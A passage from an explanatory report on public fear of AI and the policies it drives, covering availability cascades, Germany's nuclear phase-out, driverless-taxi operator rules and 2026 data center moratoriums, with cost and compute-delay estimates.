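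These cases show that cascades can happen, but not how common they are. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledged choosing cases that illustrated their theory, and they did not compare them with alarms that faded. They also wrote that cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. A year later, Sjöberg reviewed the evidence on risk perception and concluded that availability and similar shortcuts explain only a small part of how people perceive risk, and that no one had clearly shown that media coverage affects it.

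There is little direct evidence of cascades about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard, and their average estimate of the risk rose by 6 percentage points. Fifty-four people kept the same estimate, 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to give higher estimates afterwards. This fits the idea that newcomers learn their level of worry from others, but the speakers may simply have had good arguments. *The Political Backlash to Data Centers* (Rinehart, 2026) gives an example closer to a cascade, in which Facebook commenters in Illinois fixated on a data center's water use even though its cooling system would reuse its water.

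### Why long odds give little comfort

The availability heuristic leads people to misjudge probabilities. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argued that strong emotion can make people ignore probability altogether. They picture the worst outcome and react to it, whether its chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

In an experiment, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty. The median was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%, about what an economist would expect. They asked other people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%.

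Sunstein then asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was cancer, and others read a gruesome description of it. When the risk was ten times larger, the average offer rose by 173% in the first group and by 81% in the second. Sunstein had predicted the smaller rise in the second group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sunstein and Zeckhauser later wrote in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011) that payments to avoid the vividly described arsenic risk did not vary with its size. If they meant this experiment, their claim is true of the median, which stayed at $100, but not of the average.

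A large replication casts more doubt on the role of emotion. Rottenstreich and Hsee had also offered 40 people an imaginary choice between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. Seventy percent chose the kiss when the chance of getting either prize was 1%, compared with 35% when it was certain. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47% choosing the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain. They tested a pleasant outcome, so the shock result may still hold, but it needs its own replication.

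The evidence is stronger that people barely distinguish between small probabilities even when they are calm. In one study that Sunstein described, people offered to pay about the same for insurance against a risk of one in 100,000 as against a risk of one in 10 million. This limits what a regulator can achieve by announcing that an already tiny risk has fallen further.

Sunstein made an exception for cases in which nobody can assign a probability, where preparing for the worst may be sensible. That exception plausibly covers some fears about advanced AI, since there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, but not fears about driverless taxis, whose crashes researchers can count.

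### How a ready-made remedy finds a problem

Frightened people want action but usually don't specify which action. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained where specific proposals come from. He drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government between 1976 and 1979, mostly about health and transportation, and concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Specialists work on their favorite proposals for years and wait for a problem that will make one of them attractive. When a crisis or a change of government creates a brief opportunity for new policy, which Kingdon called a policy window, an advocate whose proposal is ready can attach it to the problem. Because the opportunity is brief, a finished proposal has an advantage over a better one that nobody has written yet.

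The EPA was already drafting Superfund, an ambitious law on contaminated sites, before Love Canal made the news, and Kuran and Sunstein considered the publicity crucial to the law's passage. The preparation probably helped, since the law at least addressed toxic waste.

In another case that Kuran and Sunstein describe, the remedy addressed the wrong cause. After TWA flight 800 exploded in 1996, killing 230 people, many Americans suspected a bomb. A White House commission took 45 days to propose new safeguards against terrorism, and President Clinton soon signed most of them into law, at an estimated direct cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year. Federal investigators later concluded that vapor in a fuel tank had ignited. Kuran and Sunstein warned that the measures could cause deaths, because security delays would lead some travelers to drive, which is more dangerous than flying.

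Kingdon's account is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Once a law has passed, a historian can find the event that opened the policy window and the people who had a proposal ready. To test the theory, someone would have to list the available proposals before a crisis and predict which would succeed. Kingdon also conducted his interviews in one country, half a century ago.

### Germany after Fukushima

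Germany's exit from nuclear power fits all of these accounts, and researchers have measured its cost. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. Nuclear power was a classic dread risk, and people had just seen vivid examples of the danger on television.

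Germany also had a remedy available, because a government of Social Democrats and Greens had legislated a nuclear phase-out in 2002. Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only months before the Fukushima accident. Merkel said she reversed course because if a country as technically advanced as Japan could not rule out such an accident, Germany could not either. Her argument was about probability, so panic alone does not explain the decision.

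In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to model how the electricity system would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They estimated that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power, at a cost to society of 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. In a 2019 version of the study, they estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year and a total cost of about $12 billion.

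To match that toll, the closed reactors would have had to cause an accident that killed 11,000 people every decade. The phase-out worked as a way to rid Germany of reactor accidents and stop adding to its nuclear waste, but as a way to save lives it was counterproductive during the years studied. The deaths from air pollution received far less attention than Fukushima, perhaps because doctors cannot identify which patients cleaner air would have saved.

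The main objection to the estimate is that it assumes Germany would have built the same amount of wind and solar power with its reactors open. Supporters of the phase-out argue that closing the reactors strengthened the case for renewable energy. This lowers the true cost of the phase-out only if Germany would have built less wind and solar with the reactors running. If it would have built just as much, the reactors and renewables together would have displaced more coal.

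### A human operator in every driverless taxi

In a 2025 survey by AAA, the motoring organization, about six in ten US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13% said they would trust one. That year, members of Boston's city council proposed requiring every autonomous vehicle in the city to carry a human safety operator. The Teamsters union backed similar rules elsewhere, including two California bills on heavy driverless trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills.

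Waymo, which runs the largest American driverless taxi service, has a much better crash record than public fear of driverless cars would suggest. In a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo employees compared its cars with human drivers in the same cities. Over 7.1 million miles with no one at the wheel, the cars were in 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers. A follow-up in the same journal covered 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. That is still too few miles to compare deaths, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road.

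An operator could make these cars safer by braking when the software fails, or could get bored and miss the danger. Paying an operator would also make rides more expensive, and some passengers would go back to cars with human drivers. The same problem arose with airport security in 1996. The table shows how many injury crashes would occur in 100 million miles of travel at the rates in the first study, assuming that a human drives every mile the taxis lose. Without the requirement, the taxis would have 60 such crashes.

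| Share of miles that move to human drivers | Operators prevent no crashes | Operators prevent half | Operators prevent all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 10% | 82 | 55 | 28 |
| 25% | 115 | 93 | 70 |
| 50% | 170 | 155 | 140 |
| 100% | 280 | 280 | 280 |

If operators prevented half of the taxis' crashes, the requirement would cause more injuries than it prevented once more than 12% of the miles shifted to human drivers. Even if operators prevented all of the taxis' crashes, a shift of more than 21% would increase injuries overall. A large shift is plausible because an operator earning $25 an hour in a taxi averaging 15 miles an hour would add about $1.67 to the cost of each mile.

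The assumption about replacement miles matters most. Without the taxis, some passengers would take a bus or stay home, and driverless taxis travel some miles empty that a private car would not. If people drove only a fifth of the lost miles themselves, even withdrawing the taxis completely would not increase injuries. Waymo's record also doesn't show that its competitors are safe. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits. The suspension applied only to Cruise and left safer services running.

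Supporters of an operator rule have reasons besides preventing crashes, most obviously jobs. Under the same assumptions, staffing 100 million miles a year would take about 3,300 full-time operators and cost $167 million in wages. As a safety measure, that is about $5.6 million for each injury crash prevented, even if the rule drove no passengers away and operators prevented half the crashes. For the Teamsters, though, the wages are part of the benefit. *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) argues that people who see AI as an elite project imposed on the public do not care much whether Waymo's cars are somewhat safer, and that talk of general consumer benefits is little comfort to a cab driver losing work.

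Local control is another reason people support requiring a human operator in each driverless car. San Francisco officials complained in 2023 that driverless cars were getting in the way of fire trucks, but state agencies issued the permits and the city could not refuse them. An operator could move a stalled car, a benefit that crash rates don't measure. A city with the power to set permit conditions could instead require companies to clear stalled cars quickly.

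### What death counts leave out

One objection to such calculations is that they measure only part of what people mean by risk. People also care whether they chose a danger, whether they can control it, and whether those who bear it also get the benefits. A cyclist in San Francisco never agreed to share the road with experimental driverless taxis, and a company gets most of the profit. On this view, a person may know the crash rates and still fear a driverless taxi more than an ordinary one.

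Sunstein accepted part of this, such as the view that governments should pay special attention to risks that fall on poor or disadvantaged people. But Sunstein doubted that different values explain most disagreements between experts and the public, and thought that ignorance of the facts and neglect of probability explain more of them. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), Sunstein went further and concluded that sensible laws follow statistical evidence rather than ordinary people's judgments.

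That conclusion goes too far, because statistics cannot settle whether a city should accept a small danger that its residents never agreed to. But fairness and consent do not automatically justify the measure that frightened people ask for. Germans who breathed more coal smoke after the reactors closed had not consented to it either. Requiring an operator does little for consent, since cyclists still have no say over which cars use the road. A local vote on permits would give residents a say, and a fund for displaced drivers would address fairness more directly. People who object on these grounds should prefer such measures to an operator. If they still want the operator, they are probably worried about crashes or jobs.

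### Whether the merits of a policy matter once it is popular

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht claims that once an aspect of AI attracts a lot of public attention, its politics becomes volatile and follows the public mood more than the merits of the policy. The effects of AI are spread out and hard to trace, so people can blame it for problems it did not cause. If unemployment rises for any reason, voters who already worry about automation may attribute it to AI. Politicians then use AI to support arguments they were already making. Leicht expects support for AI laws to depend heavily on how people feel about the economy and the direction of the country, and on how well politicians connect AI to existing grievances, including anger at big technology companies.

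Leicht cites the defeat of past proposals to stop states from regulating AI as an example of opportunism. Artists in Nashville and people who fear extinction opposed the proposals for different reasons, and after they won, they could not agree on what laws they wanted instead. Jasmi.news describes the same opportunism in Senator Sanders, who uses AI as a new reason for public health insurance, and in the Pentagon, which uses it as a reason to control private companies. Jasmi.news credits Leicht as an early writer on the subject, so the two accounts are not independent.

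Politico's poll on data centers and energy bills suggests that voters notice what a proposal would cost them. But the harder test of Leicht's claim is whether people would abandon a popular measure after learning that it does not work, and the pollsters did not ask about that.

A pollster could begin to test Leicht's claim by asking the same people about the same measure every month for several years. If Leicht is right, support should follow unemployment, prices and trust in technology companies more closely than it follows new evidence about the measure, and the difference should grow as AI becomes more important to the public. The pollster could also run an experiment, telling a random half of respondents that independent evaluators had found the measure ineffective. If this reduced support as much among people who call AI a top issue as among everyone else, the result would count against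 Leicht's claim.

The claim also concerns legislators, so researchers would need to study them as well as voters. They could compare AI bills that received heavy news coverage with similar bills that received little, and count how often legislators fixed flaws experts had pointed out. A lower rate for the heavily covered bills would support Leicht's claim, provided that those bills were not harder to fix in the first place.

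## Data center moratoriums

In 2026, calls to stop building data centers spread from county boards to governors and Congress, and local voters supported them almost every time they had the chance. Supporters hope a halt will lower electricity bills, keep neighborhoods quiet or slow advanced AI, but a moratorium serves some of these goals much better than others.

### How local halts became state policy

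Towns and counties acted first. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks local opposition across the United States. It found that opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025 and $98 billion between March and June 2025, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). The second figure covers eight blocked projects and nine delayed ones. Delayed projects may still go ahead. Construction was also booming in 2025, so part of the rise may reflect a larger number of projects to oppose.

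By December 2025, towns or counties in at least 14 states had imposed moratoriums (Ruddock, *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, 2025). Brookings counted at least 100 localities that had done so by late July 2026. A week later, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). State legislators introduced more than 190 bills on data centers in the first 11 months of 2025, about nine times the number for 2024 (Center on Global Energy Policy, *Data centers and their energy use*). Moratoriums have received most of the attention, but the bills also dealt with electricity rates, grid reliability and disclosure of energy use. More than two dozen became law.

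Maine nearly became the first state to adopt its own data center moratorium. Its legislature voted in 2026 to bar permits until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project that had strong local support.

On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order pausing state environmental permits for data centers that can draw at least 50 megawatts, roughly the average use of 40,000 American homes. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that the pause lasts up to a year while officials study the effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. Hochul had ruled out "a flat-out moratorium" in May. In June, the legislature passed a one-year halt that applied to data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities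 pushing back against data centers*. Hochul's order became a centerpiece of her reelection campaign.

Public pressure probably helped cause this halt, though Hochul also cited 30 pending applications. Industry may have influenced its size. The trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, preferred the governor's order to the legislature's bill, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). New Yorkers supported the order two to one in an August poll, but only 2% of likely voters in an October Quinnipiac poll named AI data centers as their most important issue in the race for governor.

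Texas had two pauses, one on grid approvals and one on permits. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to join the grid. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), responded by suspending approvals to switch on data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. On September 21 Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT finished the audit, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). The agency resumed issuing permits on November 16, although ERCOT's findings were not due until December 10. In late November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, so a developer could get permission to build a data center but be unable to connect it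 to the grid.

In October, while the permit halt was still in effect, the watchdog groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed that some construction permits for data centers were getting through, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency then shut down its automated filing system and required everyone to apply on paper.

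It is also hard to know how much construction the Texas pauses prevented. In August, the queue for grid connections held more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centers, with requests totaling more than 474 gigawatts. Texas's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it conditionally placed only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier. Thomas Gleeson, the chair of the state's utility commission, had already said in June that much of the demand would never arrive. Halting a speculative project prevents very little construction, which is also a reason to discount the billions of dollars in "blocked" investment that campaigners cite.

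In October, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek, who had already halted data centers on state land, told regulators to pause air and water pollution permits for them until July 2027. Large data centers need those permits, so the directive stops most development on private land too. Kotek wanted time to read an advisory committee's recommendations and prepare legislation for the 2027 session. Amazon called the decision abrupt and said it could lead to the loss of thousands of jobs, but Kotek's Republican opponent, Christine Drazan, also favored a moratorium, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026).

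Governor Wes Moore of Maryland signed an executive order that created a single review process for data centers of 25 megawatts or more, a task force to run it and a public website listing each project, but did not pause development, according to CBS News' *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy*. "A moratorium is a half-measure, but a task force is nothing," said Andy Ellis, the Green Party's candidate for governor, who wanted a statewide ban.

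### What voters decided

Between January and December 5, 2026, Americans voted on 49 local measures about data centers, and the industry lost 46 of them. News reports give different totals mainly because their counts end on different dates.

| Votes in 2026 | Measures | Decided against data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 3 | 6 | 6 |
| November 3 | 41 | 40 |
| December 1 (Clarksville, Arkansas) | 2 | 0 |
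| Total | 49 | 46 |

The November and earlier figures come from Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reported 40 of 41 for election day. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) added the six earlier votes, for a total of 46 of 47. Other trackers use different rules. A consulting firm cited in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counted 44 restrictive measures in November.

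Few of these measures were moratoriums. Slade, Stockton and colleagues called all 47 measures in their count moratoriums in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, written for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. Ballotpedia's breakdown lists only three moratoriums among the November measures, all in Maine and all for six months. Voters also approved five full bans, 12 partial bans, and smaller numbers of zoning rules, voter-approval requirements and financial guarantees. In 13 of the 40 losses, voters rejected something that would have helped the industry, such as rezoning land in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of the 40 only recorded local opinion and had no legal force.

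The exceptions are weak evidence that a town wanted more data centers. Harwood, North Dakota, voted 325 to 105 against extra reviews for large industrial projects. The rule would not have applied to the data center already under development there, and the mayor disputed that the vote was a referendum on data centers, according to Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026). In Clarksville, Arkansas, about 65% of roughly 1,000 voters approved bonds and a 30-year tax break for a $6.6 billion project that was already under construction. The developer, Serverfarm, had given $150,000 to the local schools. Debra Hobbs, who helped force the vote, thought this spending won people over and the city was still giving away too much, according to the Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026).

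Ohio had more data center ballot measures than any other state, and some passed by wide margins, including Sunbury's ban on large facilities, which won 79% of the vote. But projects that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). State law often protects developers with existing approvals from later rules. According to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, early market commentary suggests that new limits make existing data centers more valuable, because their owners face less competition and can charge higher rents.

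Many of the bans apply only to data centers of 25 megawatts or more. Critics quoted in the same article say that such thresholds have no clear technical basis, are hard to measure and rely on outdated figures for the size of a typical data center. A threshold also gives developers a reason to split a project into smaller ones. Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on December 15 on a measure that addresses this by counting the combined demand of multiple data centers.

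### The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill

On March 25, 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a federal moratorium, which they presented as a pause to keep humanity safe (Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The bill is separate from the superintelligence ban that Sanders proposed in September. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats (Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

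Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a site counts as an AI data center if it develops or runs AI models "at scale," a phrase the bill does not define. A site also counts, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. Purser objected in Asterisk that ordinary cloud data centers also have these features, and that AI made up only about a quarter of data center work in 2025. The objection is stronger for existing data centers than for new ones, because AI is now the main reason companies build them.

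The bill would stop construction already under way as well as new projects, and it would stop companies from upgrading the data centers they have. The halt would last until Congress passed laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release;
- workers share in the economic gains, with policies in place to prevent AI from displacing them;
- data centers built afterwards do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
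- affected communities can approve or reject each of those data centers;
- those data centers receive no subsidies and create union jobs.

One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Several conditions require results that no law can guarantee. For example, a law can make a data center pay for its own power lines, but it can't ensure that data centers never raise anyone's electricity bill. Taken literally, the conditions would make the moratorium permanent, although a later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote without meeting any of them. The conditions therefore work better as a list of demands than as a legal test.

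The export rule would take effect on the day of enactment. The Secretary of Commerce would have to ban exports of chips, and of computers and networking equipment containing them, for use in AI data centers in any country without laws comparable to those on the list. Probably no country would qualify at first, and the United States would not yet meet the standard itself. Purser argued that the rule would impose American labor and environmental priorities, many of them unrelated to AI safety, on other countries, and warned that long-lasting export controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips.

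The bill's reporting requirement has received less notice, but it may be the most useful part for people who live near a data center. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's water use, energy use, emissions and noise, and could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to verify the figures. Congress could pass this part without the moratorium.

The Ratepayer Protection Act addresses only one of these problems, the effect of nearby data centers on household electricity bills. It has advanced out of committee in the House, further than the moratorium has, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. Whether such an act lowers bills depends on whether it binds utilities and data center owners. Brookings welcomed the effort but wanted protections for ratepayers to go beyond the voluntary promises that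 some companies have made.

AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged the bill, then new, unlikely to advance in either chamber. It will expire with the current Congress in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They may have more support then, since Slade and colleagues count at least 47 candidates who ran on a federal halt and won seats in Congress. But President Trump would have to sign the bill, and he has said that communities that reject data centers are destined to become "backwards and poor."

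### Electricity bills, water and noise

Few independent measurements exist of how data centers affect their neighbors. Researchers' estimates vary widely because companies do not share data on construction and operations, according to Brookings. In Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI runs gas turbines to power a data center, a community group resorted to monitoring the air pollution itself. Texas already required companies to report their water use, but in September Governor Abbott had to order officials to enforce the rule and pursue past failures to report.

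A data center can raise or lower other people's electricity bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year for power plants and lines, and recovers them by charging 10 cents on each of the 10 billion kilowatt-hours it sells. A new data center running at about 230 megawatts around the clock would use another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it costs the utility an extra $100 million a year, the charge falls to 9.2 cents, because the data center helps pay for existing equipment. If the extra cost is $200 million, the charge stays at 10 cents, and if it is $300 million, the charge rises to 10.8 cents for everyone.

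A moratorium protects households when a data center is expensive to serve, but costs them money when it is cheap to serve. A rule that makes the data center pay for whatever the utility builds to serve it protects them in both cases. Texas regulators have proposed a standard contract of this kind, under which large customers would pay the full cost of their connection facilities and a minimum bill based on the power they reserved. Such a rule addresses the cause of the higher bills without halting construction, though heavy new demand can still raise the price of the electricity itself until someone builds more power plants.

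A moratorium's effect on electricity bills also depends on the size of the area it covers. A data center that connects to the grid in one town can raise bills across the utility's whole service region, and often across state lines, as the AI Now Institute points out in *Moratoriums*. Voters in several Ohio communities told WVXU that they feared higher bills, but banning data centers from one town protects its residents from those increases only if the developer stays off the regional grid.

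The effects of water use are more local. Meta's data center in Newton County, Georgia, reportedly accounts for about 10% of the county's daily water use, and neighbors complain of low water pressure and poor water quality. The data center may use enough water to affect pressure, but its share of use doesn't show that it caused the problem. The utility could test this by comparing the change in pressure after the data center opened with the change in nearby areas on separate mains. A moratorium keeps a new user off a strained water system, unless the developer builds in the next county and draws on the same river.

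A local moratorium addresses noise better than any other data center problem, because the sound of a cooling system does not travel far. But it does not help people who already live beside a data center. They need a noise limit at the property line and an official who measures the sound level.

Oregon's pause comes closest, on paper, to being useful by Brookings' test of data, transparency and cooperation. It has an end date, an advisory committee and a legislative session to act on the committee's advice. New York told its environmental department to identify possible new rules but has yet to show what they will be. Texas did well on data and badly on transparency. ERCOT got answers from 93% of the 465 projects it asked, but regulators resumed issuing permits before anyone outside had seen the results. Maryland's website will show each project's expected demand for power and water, which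 a state can publish without stopping construction. Because those figures will be projections, someone will still have to measure what the buildings actually use.

Brookings expected unrest to continue where officials wasted a pause, and Coweta County, Georgia, fits that prediction. The county imposed a 180-day moratorium that the AI Now Institute lists as a strong example. In April 2026, its commissioners voted 3 to 2 to rezone land, some of it previously set aside for rural conservation, for a campus of nine data center buildings. According to CBS News' *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*, residents then gathered 11,065 valid signatures, 94 more than they needed, for a January 2027 referendum that would undo the rezoning and ban data centers throughout the county. Kristin Wade, a technology worker who collected signatures, would rather see data centers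 in industrial areas than ban them, but the ballot will not offer that option.

### How much a halt would slow AI

Purser predicted that companies would build elsewhere because data centers mostly need land, power, cooling, cables and chips, and all of these except the most advanced chips are available in many countries. Nuclear weapons programs, by contrast, need rare materials that governments can control. Purser noted that data center capacity in the Middle East is on course to more than triple in five years, from 1 gigawatt to 3.3.

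Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because of their demands on energy and land, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to data centers in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Purser took this as evidence of displacement. The evidence is suggestive, but nobody knows how much of that investment Singapore would have received without the pause, and companies can more easily avoid a city-state with large neighbors than the United States. The pause may also have worked for Singapore, since it wasn't trying to reduce the world's compute, only to save its own land and energy.

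The effect of displacement can be estimated from the growth rate of computing power. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (by the research group Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If total computing power grows at the same rate, and a halt reduces it by a fraction f below what companies planned, the world reaches any given level of computing power 9 × log2(1/(1 − f)) months later.

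If a moratorium blocks 20% of planned world compute and companies rebuild half of that elsewhere, compute ends up 10% below plan. The delay is then 9 × log2(1/0.9), or about 1.4 months. The table gives the delay for different values of both assumptions.

| Share of planned world compute blocked | None rebuilt elsewhere | Half rebuilt | 80% rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9 months | 1.4 months | 0.5 months |
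| 50% | 9.0 months | 3.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 75% | 18.0 months | 6.1 months | 2.1 months |

A slower underlying trend makes each delay longer. With a doubling time of 12 months instead of nine, the 10% reduction would cause a delay of 1.8 months. Town and county moratoriums would cause much shorter delays than the one in the table's top row. If all of them together blocked 2% of world compute and companies replaced nine-tenths of it, the delay would be less than a day with a nine-month doubling time.

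A complete worldwide halt on new compute for one year would delay compute growth by 12 months, leaving the world with about 60% less compute than planned at the end of the year. Suppose instead that only the United States stopped, and that half of the year's new compute would have gone there. The delay would be 4.7 months if companies built none of that compute abroad, and 2.1 months if they built half of it abroad.

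The bill's effect on AI therefore depends more on its export rule than on its halt on data center construction. If the rule worked, American chips could not go into new data centers in the United States or most other countries, and the result would be closer to the worldwide halt than to the table's top row. Critics who say companies would simply build abroad underestimate the rule's effect. But a rule that cut off nearly every ally at once would be very hard to pass and harder to keep, and it would not cover chips that China makes for itself.

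A year without data center construction would probably delay frontier AI by less than a year, though how much less is guesswork. Existing data centers would keep running, and their owners could shift computing power from serving customers to training new models, spend more on better algorithms, and prepare power supplies for when construction resumed. If chipmakers kept producing and customers stockpiled the chips, compute could jump at that point, and dangerous capabilities might arrive faster than anyone had prepared for. However, a compute shortage would also slow work on algorithms, because researchers need compute to test them, and the bill's ban on upgrades would stop companies from replacing old chips with better ones in the same building.

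A delay is worth having if people use it, and Purser asked what supporters planned to do with the time. The bill would not fund safety research or create the agency that would have to approve AI products, so Congress could let the months pass and face the same risks slightly later. A halt in one country also gives its competitors time to catch up. The bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to slowing down, but both said this only on the condition that other countries did too. A treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, with inspectors checking how large data centers use their compute, would meet that condition but would be far harder to get than an American law.

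If the federal bill makes AI safety look like a left-wing cause, as Purser warned it might, or ties it to weak claims about water, later proposals to regulate frontier models may lose Republican votes they need, even after the halt ends. The bill's list of sponsors gives this worry some support. The state record gives it less, because Abbott and Drazan are Republicans, as is Representative Nancy Mace, who has supported a moratorium in South Carolina. Opposition to data centers is bipartisan, but supporting a halt over electricity bills doesn't commit a politician to any position on advanced AI.

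### What supporters hope to win

Supporters mostly defend local moratoriums on grounds other than slowing AI. The AI Now Institute argues that local governments need time. A county may have no zoning category for a data center when the first application arrives, and officials deciding under old rules may approve a project they would reject a year later. The institute recommends at least 180 days so that officials can notify residents and hear from them while rewriting the zoning code. Groton, Connecticut, used a one-year moratorium this way. It paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500, so the permanent size limit was looser than the temporary one.

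A moratorium also gives communities time to get information. Ruddock wrote that communities had asked for years for simple concessions, such as being told how much water Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, were using before the company built two more. A company that already has its permits has little reason to answer, but during a moratorium the officials asking can still refuse to let it build.

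This is a form of bargaining power, and there are signs that it works. *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (WVXU, 2026) reports that shortly after the November votes, the industry group Infrastructure for America published a "Good Actor Pledge" with seven commitments, including paying for power, using little water and creating local jobs. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, said that the industry needed to build more trust and that he hoped to persuade towns to remove their bans. The timing suggests that the votes prompted the pledge, but the pledge is useful to a town only if the town can enforce it. Perry, a village in Ohio, passed an ordinance that requires developers who want tax breaks to give financial guarantees for the jobs and revenue they promise.

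A town has bargaining power only if it is willing to approve a data center eventually. A permanent ban gives a developer nothing to bargain for, unless the developer believes that voters might reverse it. The town's bargaining power also depends on the developer's alternatives. A town can ask for a lot if its site has spare grid capacity and a fast fiber connection, because such sites are hard to replace, but a developer may leave a town that has only ordinary farmland. Purser made a related argument against the federal bill, saying that the country loses its influence over data centers when they move abroad.

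For people worried about advanced AI, the bill may be more useful as a way to build a coalition than as a law. A reader of Purser's article argued that because the bill addresses concerns about jobs and the environment, it introduces people with those concerns to risks they might otherwise dismiss. The reader compared this with the movement for more housing, which unites developers, free-market economists and socialists who disagree about nearly everything else. On this argument, the bill could help safety advocates even though it has little chance of passing, but whether they should join such a coalition is disputed.

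Supporters also accept that city and county moratoriums are not enough. The AI Now Institute concedes that they can push data centers into neighboring areas with weaker protections. It cites an xAI project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affects the same air and water. The institute calls this a collective action problem and concludes that states, and then Congress, should impose time-limited halts while they write rules for everyone. It also wants any federal law to bar preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, so that towns could keep stricter rules. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill does not bar preemption.

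The Memphis example supports common rules across a region more clearly than it supports a moratorium. If Tennessee and Mississippi had the same limits on gas turbine emissions and the same rules on who pays for power lines, xAI would have gained little on either count by moving. Each town could still refuse a data center because of its noise.

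## Bans and restrictions adopted soon after an alarm

Counties usually pause data centers before any are built, but chatbots and deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio made with AI) reached millions of people before officials had studied them. Governments have restricted some of these products within days or months of an alarming event.

Legislating quickly after an alarm leads to mistakes. When nobody has measured a harm, legislators have to judge its size from the event that alarmed them, which an availability cascade may already have exaggerated. Drafters who don't test a definition against everyday uses may ban a parody, or miss a product that does the same damage. Officials also have little time to find out what people will use instead of whatever is banned. But waiting can let the harm continue, which is especially serious when the harm is a death.

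### Italy's ChatGPT ban

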